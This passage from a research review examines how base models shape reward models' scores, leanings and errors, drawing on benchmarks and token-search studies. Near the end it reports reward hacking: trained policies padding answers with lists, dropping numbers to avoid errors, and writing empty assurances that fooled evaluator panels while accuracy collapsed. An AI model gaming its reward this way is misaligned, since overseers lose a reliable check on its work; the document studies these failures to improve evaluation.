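Supervised fine-tuning helped in both experiments. On RewardBench, it added 11.3 points, a relative gain of 15.5%, with the same preference data. Most of the gain came from safety, which rose from 64.7% to 84.9%, and Chat-Hard, which rose from 53.7% to 70.8%. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the many related examples a model sees during instruction tuning. Imitating good answers may make answer quality more prominent in the hidden state, so that training on the same labels gives it more weight. Instruction tuning could also teach the model new distinctions, which would fit the scores too.

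The experiments give different results for the later training stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found a loss of four points between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, largely in reasoning, and suggested that alignment training slightly degrades other abilities. Malik and colleagues found no loss on average, though factual accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.4% and safety fell from 89.8% to 86.4%. They trained on about 350,000 pairs, far more than HelpSteer2 contains, and used a different loss and a different test. Both results come from a single series of models, so it remains unclear whether developers should avoid base models that have had the later training.

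Particular skills also carry over. On the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on the same data scored 61.7%. The Qwen reward model also beat one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 69.9%. Qwen models are known for being good at mathematics, and the advantage was there before instruction tuning, since a reward model built on the pretrained-only version scored 68.3%.

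### Larger base models trained on forum votes

Isolating the effect of model size requires one family of models and a lot of data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, and the answer with more net votes is labeled as preferred. The team trained reward models built on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the Bradley-Terry loss with one pass through the data.

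They had chosen StackExchange after it gave better results than Reddit or Quora in a trial with 800,000 pairs from each forum. In the same trial, reward models trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% on RewardBench, against 84.4% for models trained on the whole site, and the two groups predicted people's choices between chatbot answers equally well. Votes on mathematics answers contain little direct information about what makes a good chatbot reply. It seems likely that the base model already represented something like answer quality across subjects, and that training on the votes taught the reward model to use it.

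As training went on, Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 other test sets and found three patterns.

The loss fell steadily for every model size on tests that pair a good answer with a deliberately flawed one. The flawed answer contains a factual error, goes off topic or leaves part of the question unanswered.

Results differed on six tests with objectively correct answers, which covered code, mathematics, science and following instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on some of the harder ones, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion model improved on all six. The smaller models had the same votes to learn from, so they presumably lacked the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

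More data did not reduce the loss on subjective preferences at any model size. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of label: choices by ordinary users of a chatbot comparison site, ratings by trained annotators, and judgments by GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models performed about equally well on all three.

In the 72-billion-parameter model's training run, the loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and take it to mean that the model had found a more general representation of preference. Their evidence is the training loss and the gradients, which can't show what the model had learned.

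### The explanation by style

Larger models did better on factual questions but no better on people's preferences. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was due to differences over style. Length and formatting affected their reward models' scores less as the models grew, while the AI judge and many of the people liked long, heavily formatted answers.

To separate style from content, they predicted each label from a weighted sum,

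$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z,$$

where $D$ is the difference between the reward model's two scores and $Z$ holds the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold phrases. They fitted $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta$ to the labels. If the judges like long answers more than the reward model does, the style term makes up the difference, and the loss no longer penalizes the reward model for it.

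With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on human labels, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. Style therefore seems to explain part of why size appeared not to matter. It doesn't explain why more training data failed to help, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open. The results on the trained annotators' labels are especially hard to explain by style, because correcting for it hardly changed them and the loss still did not fall.

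Disagreement between people may account for some of what remains. If 70% of people would choose answer A in every pair, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing, which leaves little room for a visible trend. The loss can also rise while accuracy stays the same. A reward model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly has a loss of 0.61 if its scores always differ by 1, and 0.95 if they always differ by 3. Long training on forum votes could make a model overconfident about matters of taste.

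The style analysis also shows that the reward models relied on answer length. Early in training, they picked the right answer in 82% of the forum pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of those where voters had preferred the shorter one. With further training, the first figure stayed about level and the second slowly rose. Predictions also became less correlated with length as the models grew. This favors the optimists, since more capable models relied less on length as a shortcut.

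However, the voters' choices were also correlated with length, though always less than the reward models' predictions were. Larger models relied somewhat less on length, which brought them closer to the voters. Both the optimistic and the pessimistic account predict this. They would differ over whether an even larger model would rely on length less than the voters do in cases where the voters are wrong, but no model in the experiment relied on length less than the voters did.

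Whether more training appears to help can depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 answers, then entered the winners in two standard AI-judged tests. In Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. In Alpaca Eval, where the judge simply picks the answer people would prefer and tends to favor longer ones, the 72-billion-parameter model's results peaked at 0.6 million pairs. The selected answers got shorter as training continued.

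### When the data matters more than the base model

Wang and colleagues next used their forum-trained models as starting points for ordinary preference training, and compared them with Qwen2.5 models that had not had the forum training. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models on mathematics, a broad test of academic knowledge, and human choices between chatbot answers, with all scores corrected for style.

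| Preference data | Base model size | Mathematics | Knowledge | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | 7 billion | 71.0 | 63.6 | 63.3 |
| 7,000 comparisons | 72 billion | 69.9 | 70.2 | 64.8 |
| 15 million forum pairs, then the same 7,000 | 7 billion | 71.6 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| 15 million forum pairs, then the same 7,000 | 72 billion | 77.2 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| 800,000 comparisons | 7 billion | 79.0 | 68.0 | 66.2 |
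| 800,000 comparisons | 72 billion | 79.4 | 79.0 | 68.1 |

With only 7,000 comparisons, the model with ten times as many parameters was about a point worse at mathematics than the smaller one. After training on forum votes first, it was more than five points better. The votes can't have supplied this knowledge on their own, because they improved the smaller model by only 0.6 points. The most natural explanation is that the large base model could already tell good mathematics from bad, but 7,000 comparisons were too few to make the reward depend on it. More data helped to close this gap between what the model represents and what it rewards. The reward models differ less in predicting human choices (last column), where the best is less than five points above the worst.

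Good data can also make up for a small base model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of labels, using search engines and running code where necessary. Strong language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples. The researchers repeatedly looked for new pairs like the ones their current reward model got wrong. Reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human involvement.

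Liu and colleagues' reward models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The version built on Qwen3-1.7B averaged 75.2% over seven benchmarks, ahead of the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%. Qwen3 is a newer family than Llama 3.1, which the earlier model was built on, so a better small base model might explain some of the result. But the version built on Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta released in 2024, averaged 77.1%, and better data must account for most of that improvement.

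Larger models still scored higher when the data was fixed. The four Qwen3 versions scored 70.9%, 75.2%, 77.8% and 79.3% in order of size. The large older model also stayed ahead of the 1.7-billion-parameter one on both versions of RewardBench, by 95.1% to 90.3% and by 76.5% to 68.3%. The data includes judgments by large language models, and a small reward model trained on these labels can acquire distinctions that its own base model might never have drawn. Some of the understanding came from the labels, so the result doesn't show that a base model's understanding is unimportant. These scores don't measure how well the reward models resist deliberate attack.

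Malik and colleagues found that the choice of preference data could matter more than a ninefold increase in model size. They trained reward models from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B on two datasets, the Tulu preference data, which GPT-4o had labeled, and an earlier Skywork collection. With the Tulu data, the reward model scored 74.3% on factual accuracy and 71.3% on Focus, a category in which the wrong answers reply to a slightly different question. With the Skywork data, it scored 62.9% on factual accuracy and 93.7% on Focus. Using the 70-billion-parameter version of the base model with the Tulu data raised factual accuracy by only about five points, to 79.6%, and lowered Focus to 63.2%.

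That fall in Focus is one of the few cases where a larger base model made a worse reward model with the same data, and it recurred when Malik and colleagues combined the two datasets. They tried many more training settings with the small models than with the large ones, which may have put the large models at a disadvantage. The usual practice is to train for a single pass through the data, but they found that a second pass sometimes helped, and eight of their 18 best reward models had trained for two.

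### Accuracy and the policy that results

A more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues first tested how closely the two are related using best-of-N selection. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from a Tulu model to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

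They then used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and the published model trained on the same preferences with DPO averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the DPO model's.

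Building the reward model and the policy from the same model mattered more than the reward model's accuracy. When the reward model was built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3, the trained policy was much worse, although the Llama reward models were among the most accurate. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 share a pretrained model and differ only in later training. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the leading model itself.

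The researchers offer no firm explanation for the effect of the base model, but they found a related bias. They had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model ranked the answers of its own base model, or of close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data it had learned from. This is one of several biases that differ between model families, and an accuracy score doesn't reveal it unless the benchmark happens to compare answers from the relevant models.

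### Prompted judges and research proposals

A developer can also skip training a reward model and ask a language model which answer is better. Used this way, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first when Malik and colleagues published their rankings in June 2025. It scored 77.2%, just ahead of a reward model built on Gemma 2 27B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger and generally more capable model in the same series, scored 67.7%. A month later, Liu and colleagues reported 78.2% for a reward model built on Qwen3-8B.

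These benchmarks mostly concern qualities that someone can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a harder kind of judgment, the quality of proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's judgment an estimated 77% of the time.

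The best language model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels and the worst with about 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Its agreement rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 60% at the highest.

One cause of the language models' failures was that they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions asked judges not to dwell on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs it affected. Similarly, a reward model that has learned to value direct answers to requests may apply that standard where its designers want a different one.

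The result is limited evidence about reward models. Baig and colleagues prompted the language models rather than training a reward head on them, and a model may represent a distinction that it fails to use when prompted. The labels are also less reliable than those in an arithmetic test. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that they had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. Finally, assessing proposals is only one part of research judgment.

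### Why accuracy does not identify the rewarded concept

Accuracy records only how often the better answer gets the higher score. Two reward models that rely on different concepts have the same accuracy if those concepts usually favor the same answer. Suppose a shortcut such as length points to the better answer in a share $q$ of the test pairs and to the worse one in the rest. Overall accuracy is then

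$$A = q\,A_{\text{agree}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{conflict}},$$

where $A_{\text{agree}}$ is the accuracy on pairs where length points the right way and $A_{\text{conflict}}$ the accuracy on the others. If $q$ is 0.9 and a reward model scores 90% overall, it could be right in every easy pair and wrong in every conflict. It could equally be right in every conflict and in 89% of the easy pairs. The overall score fits either case, and a policy in training will seek out the conflicts.

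Benchmark designers respond by including more conflicts, as in Chat-Hard and the tests with planted flaws. This rules out the shortcuts they thought of, but it can introduce new ones. Malik and colleagues took some of the wrong answers to their factual questions from language models instructed to make subtle mistakes, and others from models that erred unintentionally. Reward models were better at catching the deliberate errors. Deliberate errors may contain cues that unintentional ones lack, so some of the steady improvement on planted flaws that Wang and colleagues observed could be improvement at detecting those cues.

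Gains on one benchmark also may not carry over to others. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80% to more than 90%, scores on seven newer benchmarks sometimes rose but sometimes fell or stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so their high scores are weaker evidence than 16 independent successes would be.

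Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are, which has a large effect on the trained policy. RewardBench 2 includes a small category that takes this into account. When the request is to name a color of the rainbow, for example, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between two right answers, such as "red" and "green". With the combined preference data, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6% in this category, and one built on the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B scored 60.6%. This gap is much wider than the one in their overall accuracy.

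The benchmark's labels may contain the same errors as the reward model. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge which answers were accurate, and discarded the roughly 30% of cases in which the two disagreed. If both models repeated the same popular misconception, the benchmark would label it accurate. A reward model whose base model had learned that misconception in pretraining would then be marked correct for preferring it.

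## Values and errors that come from the base model

For many pairs of responses, preference data do not determine which one a reward model should score higher. Experiments since 2023 have found that the scores in these cases depend partly on the base model, even when the labels and the training method are the same.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for this influence with a method they call exhaustive token search. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary includes word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code, and has about 128,000 tokens for a reward model built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Because the search covers every token,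 it finds the highest-scoring one-token answer without relying on researchers to guess candidates.

They searched ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3, for the tokens each model scored highest and lowest. Two of the ten, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, came from the same developer, who had trained both on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model's highest-scoring tokens were mostly spellings of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and included the obscure word "sonder". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and "opportunity" and "discovery" also ranked high. The lowest-scoring tokens differed even more. They were slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly broken bits of code in the Llama-based model.

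Because one pair of models is weak evidence, the researchers also measured how similar the ten models' rankings were. The base model alone explained about a quarter of the variation. But when they added each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, position explained nearly all of it, and the base model's contribution became small and statistically doubtful. The three largest Gemma-based models held positions 2, 3 and 5, while all the Llama-based ones fell between 10 and 20. Position and base model were so closely related that data from ten models could hardly separate their effects.

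The search also found what looks like an inherited error. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models for the question about the best thing ever and in seven for the question about the worst. How often people use a word has no bearing on whether the thing it names is good, but models learn word frequency in pretraining, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this knowledge affects the reward. Part of the effect came from pleasant words being more common in English. After the researchers adjusted for emotional tone, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Their explanation is plausible, but the effect could also arise if common words appear more often in the answers that labelers chose.

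Several models also gave very low scores to the names of minority groups, but this error probably has a different origin. On a list of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a ranking website had compared, "Black people" ranked about 200th among the visitors and 6,591st on average among the reward models. Models from both base families showed the pattern. The researchers suspect it comes from the preference data, in which such names appear disproportionately in unsafe answers that labelers rejected.

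### Agency words and communion words

To measure the contrast between "love" and "freedom", Christian and colleagues (2026) used a distinction from psychology between agency and communion. Agency is the pursuit of individual goals, expressed in words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", while communion concerns relationships with other people, expressed in words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists have compiled and validated a dictionary of words for both.

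The team had the same ten reward models score 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions asked for the best or greatest thing, in varied wording, and half asked for the worst. Scoring only dictionary words, instead of the whole vocabulary, made it practical to ask so many questions.

For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving high scores to words like "success" regardless of the question.

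The effect sizes, measured by Cohen's d, were between 0.40 and 0.43, which psychologists call a medium effect. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the ranks followed bell curves, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

Communion words outnumbered agency words at the top of both families' lists, so the Llama-based models lean toward agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

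A second dictionary, which sorts words by five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For negative questions, only the difference on care reversed as expected. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction for both kinds of question, so they may reflect a preference for certain words more than a judgment about what is good.

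Public reward models differ in size and training as well as in base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion, and five developers trained the ten models with different methods. Comparing finished models can't rule out that some of these differences produced the split.

### The same split in the base models

If the leaning came from the base models, it should be visible before any preference training. Christian and colleagues asked two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the same 54 questions and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model gave them as the answer. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal for negative questions. The versions with only pretraining also showed it, so instruction tuning cannot be the only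 source of the split.

The team then compared the language models across the whole vocabulary, using the implicit reward described earlier, $\beta \ln(\pi_2/\pi_1)$. In theory, training a language model $\pi_1$ on this reward would turn it into $\pi_2$. Llama was not trained from Gemma, but one can still calculate the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama and find which tokens it scores highest and lowest.

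Used directly, the formula gives silly results. A language model assigns tiny probabilities to tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens, and the ratio between two tiny numbers can be enormous. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. Writing $p$ for a token's probability under the first model and $q$ for its probability under the second, their mixture-weighted log ratio is

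$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p).$$

An invented example shows what the weighting does.

| Token | Gemma's probability, $p$ | Llama's probability, $q$ | $\ln q - \ln p$ | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000001 | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

The unweighted ratio puts the code fragment first, although neither model would ever output it. The weighted version puts "Freedom" first and "Love" last.

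The researchers tested the measure on a model with a known leaning. They trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the greatest thing with words from a set of ten, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", and compared it with the original. Of eight candidate measures, the MWLR and one other were best at recovering the ten words under varied test conditions. The researchers chose the MWLR because swapping the two models only flips the sign of every score.

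Of the 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest on the real pair. "Love" scored second lowest, ahead of only a formatting mark for bold type. The method did not single out agency or communion, so this is better evidence than the dictionary test that the contrast between them is among the largest differences between the two models' answers to this question.

The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, all instruction-tuned, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap between their scores mostly grew with model size. With Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the gap was 0.89 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 1.45 for the 9-billion one and 1.94 for the 27-billion one. For a given Gemma model, larger Llama models also gave larger gaps, with one exception.

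Some of this growth may occur because larger models put more of their probability on a single answer, which raises the MWLR even when the top answers keep the same order. The 21 comparisons also cover only language models answering one question, so they don't establish that reward models built on larger base models differ more. They are still evidence against the hope that the leanings of different families fade as the models improve.

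Single tokens can also mislead. The tokens with the highest scores in Llama's favor include the fragments "Un" and "Har", which could begin "Unity" and "Harmony", and "Friend", which could begin "Friendship". All three completed words would be communion words, but a search that stops after one token can't count them.

### Training on identical data

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models, so that only the base model differed. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the Bradley-Terry loss with the same settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 preference pairs from a Skywork collection, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection called Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved a copy of each model and used it to score the full vocabulary again.

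With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved copy. It narrowed over the first four copies as the models moved toward each other, then stayed about the same for the rest of the 9,578 steps. During the narrowing, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The labels evidently contained some information about these words, but not enough to make the two models score them the same way.

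This pattern fits the earlier derivation, in which the base model's internal geometry determines how preferences generalize to unlabeled cases. Christian and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and they say that explaining the inheritance will require tools for inspecting a model's internals.

More training data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, and it made little difference which collection the data came from. With roughly 100,000 pairs, the gap largely closed. The researchers also built reward models from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and these leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. Their distance from the other models did not shrink during training on the Skywork data and may have grown. It remained after training on the largest set, which had 106,000 pairs. If the labels alone determined how reward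 models rank these words, all three base models should have led to the same ranking.

The gap also persisted in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Both were "generalizable reward models", a design from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024). Training keeps the base model's word-prediction layer alongside the reward head and penalizes changes that would damage the model's ability to write text. The penalty is meant to preserve what the base model knows, but it could easily preserve a leaning too. These results therefore don't show that 630,000 preference pairs would be too few to close the gap in an ordinary reward model. The two models that first drew attention to "love" and "freedom" also used this design.

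The training method in the controlled runs may also have preserved the base models' leanings. To save computation, Christian and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, a common technique called low-rank adaptation. Changing all the weights might have moved the models further from their starting points. The trained models came from three families and had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the test covered one contrast between values.

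Answers of ordinary length are largely untested. In 2025, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens, a method adapted from research on attacking language models. For the small Gemma-based model, the best two- and three-token answers they found were built around "LOVE" and "LIFE". Longer searches produced ungrammatical strings with similar themes. A search on a Gemma-based model can show that its leaning extends beyond one token, but not that a Llama-based model would score a full paragraph of advice differently.

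### A leaning is not an understanding

Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models presumably both represent love and freedom as concepts, but differ in how much each concept adds to the score. Both families gave high scores to communion words when asked for the greatest thing, and neither confused those words with insults or code. The difference in scores doesn't suggest that Llama-based models understand love less well.

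This finding is compatible with Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that good predictors will converge on the same concepts, because two models may share concepts but weigh them differently. It counts more against the hope that a developer will get the right priorities without working for them. Two base models that are good at arithmetic must give the same answers to sums, but nothing similar forces them to rank freedom and love the same way, and the difference between Llama and Gemma seems to be greater in larger models.

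Neither leaning is the correct one, so it would be wrong to call one reward model accurate and the other biased. The 12,515 visitors to the ranking website put "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' and 0.55 with one another. The visitors' rankings don't provide a correct answer either, because the visitors were not a representative sample, and a better sample would still include people who disagree. A developer might reasonably want the score to be neutral here, or to depend on the user, but standard preference data doesn't record either preference.

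A base model's leaning can strongly affect a policy because training may apply it twice, once through the policy's starting point and once through the reward model. Suppose a base model gives "Freedom" three times the probability of "Love", and a reward model built on it scores "Freedom" higher by 0.5. If the policy also starts from that base model and $\beta = 0.1$, full optimization multiplies the original ratio by $e^5$, or about 148, so the policy answers "Freedom" about 445 times as often as "Love". The KL penalty does not correct the leaning, because it keeps the policy close to a model that shares it. Malik and colleagues found that policies turn out better when they share a base model with the reward model. If so, developers have a practical reason to use the same base model for both, even though this applies the leaning twice.

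### Value trade-offs in trained policies

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in policies. Their test came from research on politeness. A friend has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it between one and five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases such as "not amazing". From many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much weight the language model gives to three goals, through the formula

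$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first term measures how well the phrase conveys the true rating, and the second measures how good the phrase makes the listener feel. The third measures how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project.

Murthy and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models on two preference datasets: UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, and an Anthropic dataset that emphasizes being helpful and harmless. They trained each model on each dataset with both DPO and PPO, for a total of eight runs. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Throughout, Qwen gave more weight to conveying the true rating than Llama did, and less to self-presentation.

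The data also had an effect. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information in both models, and Anthropic's data raised the weight on the listener's feelings. But in most estimates, each dataset moved the two models in the same direction and left a gap between them. An exception was the balance that speakers wanted to project, which ended at about the same value in all four PPO runs.

Persistence is less surprising in a policy than in a reward model, because training penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting model, while the standard method for training reward models has no such penalty. All the PPO runs also used the same reward model, built on Llama 3, so they can't show what a Qwen-based reward model would have done. The two studies also can't be combined into a description of each model family, because Qwen leaned toward communion in one test and toward blunt information in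 the other, and the tests used different questions and model sizes.

### Differences that come from chance

Llama and Gemma have different developers, data and designs, any of which could produce a leaning. An older experiment removed nearly all these differences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which part of the same text collection the model saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

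The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out preference pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for best-of-N selection. Reward models that shared a pretraining run with the one making the selection rated its choices much higher than reward models from other runs did. With 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. The difference persisted at larger sizes.

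Chance in pretraining therefore affects the reward more than chance in fine-tuning does, even when the pretraining text comes from the same source. Such inherited differences may not reflect anything a developer would call knowledge or values. But chance in a single run probably doesn't explain the difference between Llama and Gemma, because that difference appeared at every model size the researchers compared.

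If reward models from different pretraining runs make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on summarization with best-of-N selection, using a larger reward model to compare each selected summary with one from the original policy. The selected summary scored higher in 85.3% of cases when it was selected using a single reward model, 87.3% using the average of five models that shared a pretraining run, and 90% using the average of five from different runs.

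Averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs did not prevent any of the following errors. When the researchers trained a helpful assistant with reinforcement learning, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided getting them wrong.

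The labels explain only some of the reward models' shared preferences. Labelers slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences. But lists were equally common in the assistant answers they chose and the ones they rejected. All the reward models had the same architecture, the same kind of pretraining text and the same labels, so the experiment can't show which of these produced the shared preference for lists.

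### Combining different model families

Mixing base models from different developers ought to give more varied errors than changing a random seed. How much averaging can help depends on how much of the error is common to all members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each model's error on an answer as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is the part that all models share and $u_j$ is particular to model $j$. If the parts are independent, the average of $J$ models has an error with variance

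$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Adding models reduces the second term but not the first. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for policies trained on an averaged reward.

Disagreement between the models does not reveal the shared part, because $c$ raises or lowers every model's score equally. Afrin and Shihab prove the stronger result that no analysis of the scores alone can detect it. For example, if all the models overrate confident answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were that much better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence of quality.

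They also measured how many independent judges a real panel is worth. If the errors of $J$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Panels of four, drawn from three model families, were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Their two-member panels both came from one family, so they could not compare mixed panels with single-family ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models used as judges was worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

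Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a mixed panel of evaluators under optimization. They trained a Qwen model on grade-school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the Qwen model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose above 90%. When training ran much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

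Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of the Qwen model and three models from other families, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training as before, and the policy again found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators were prompted language models with no reward head or preference training, so common preference labels cannot explain their shared weakness. Pretraining on similar human writing might explain it, or a general difficulty in checking confident solutions. The collapse largely disappeared when they gave the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems.

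## Tests with changed conditions and imperfect labels

Testing a reward model on pairs where the intended concept and a substitute favor different answers can show which one it learned. Accuracy on pairs like those in training cannot show this, because both favor the same answers there. Suppose the better answer is always the longer one in the training data and always the shorter one in the test data. A reward model that learned to judge quality should score close to 100% on the test, and one that learned to measure length should score close to 0%. A score near 50% suggests that the reward depends on neither.

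A low score could also mean that the base model does not represent the distinction. To check, researchers can train a second copy of the base model on pairs like those in the test. If the copy does well, a reward model built on that base model can learn the distinction, and the first reward model's training pairs did not require it. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the way developers construct preference pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

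### Transfer to other subjects, harder problems and another language

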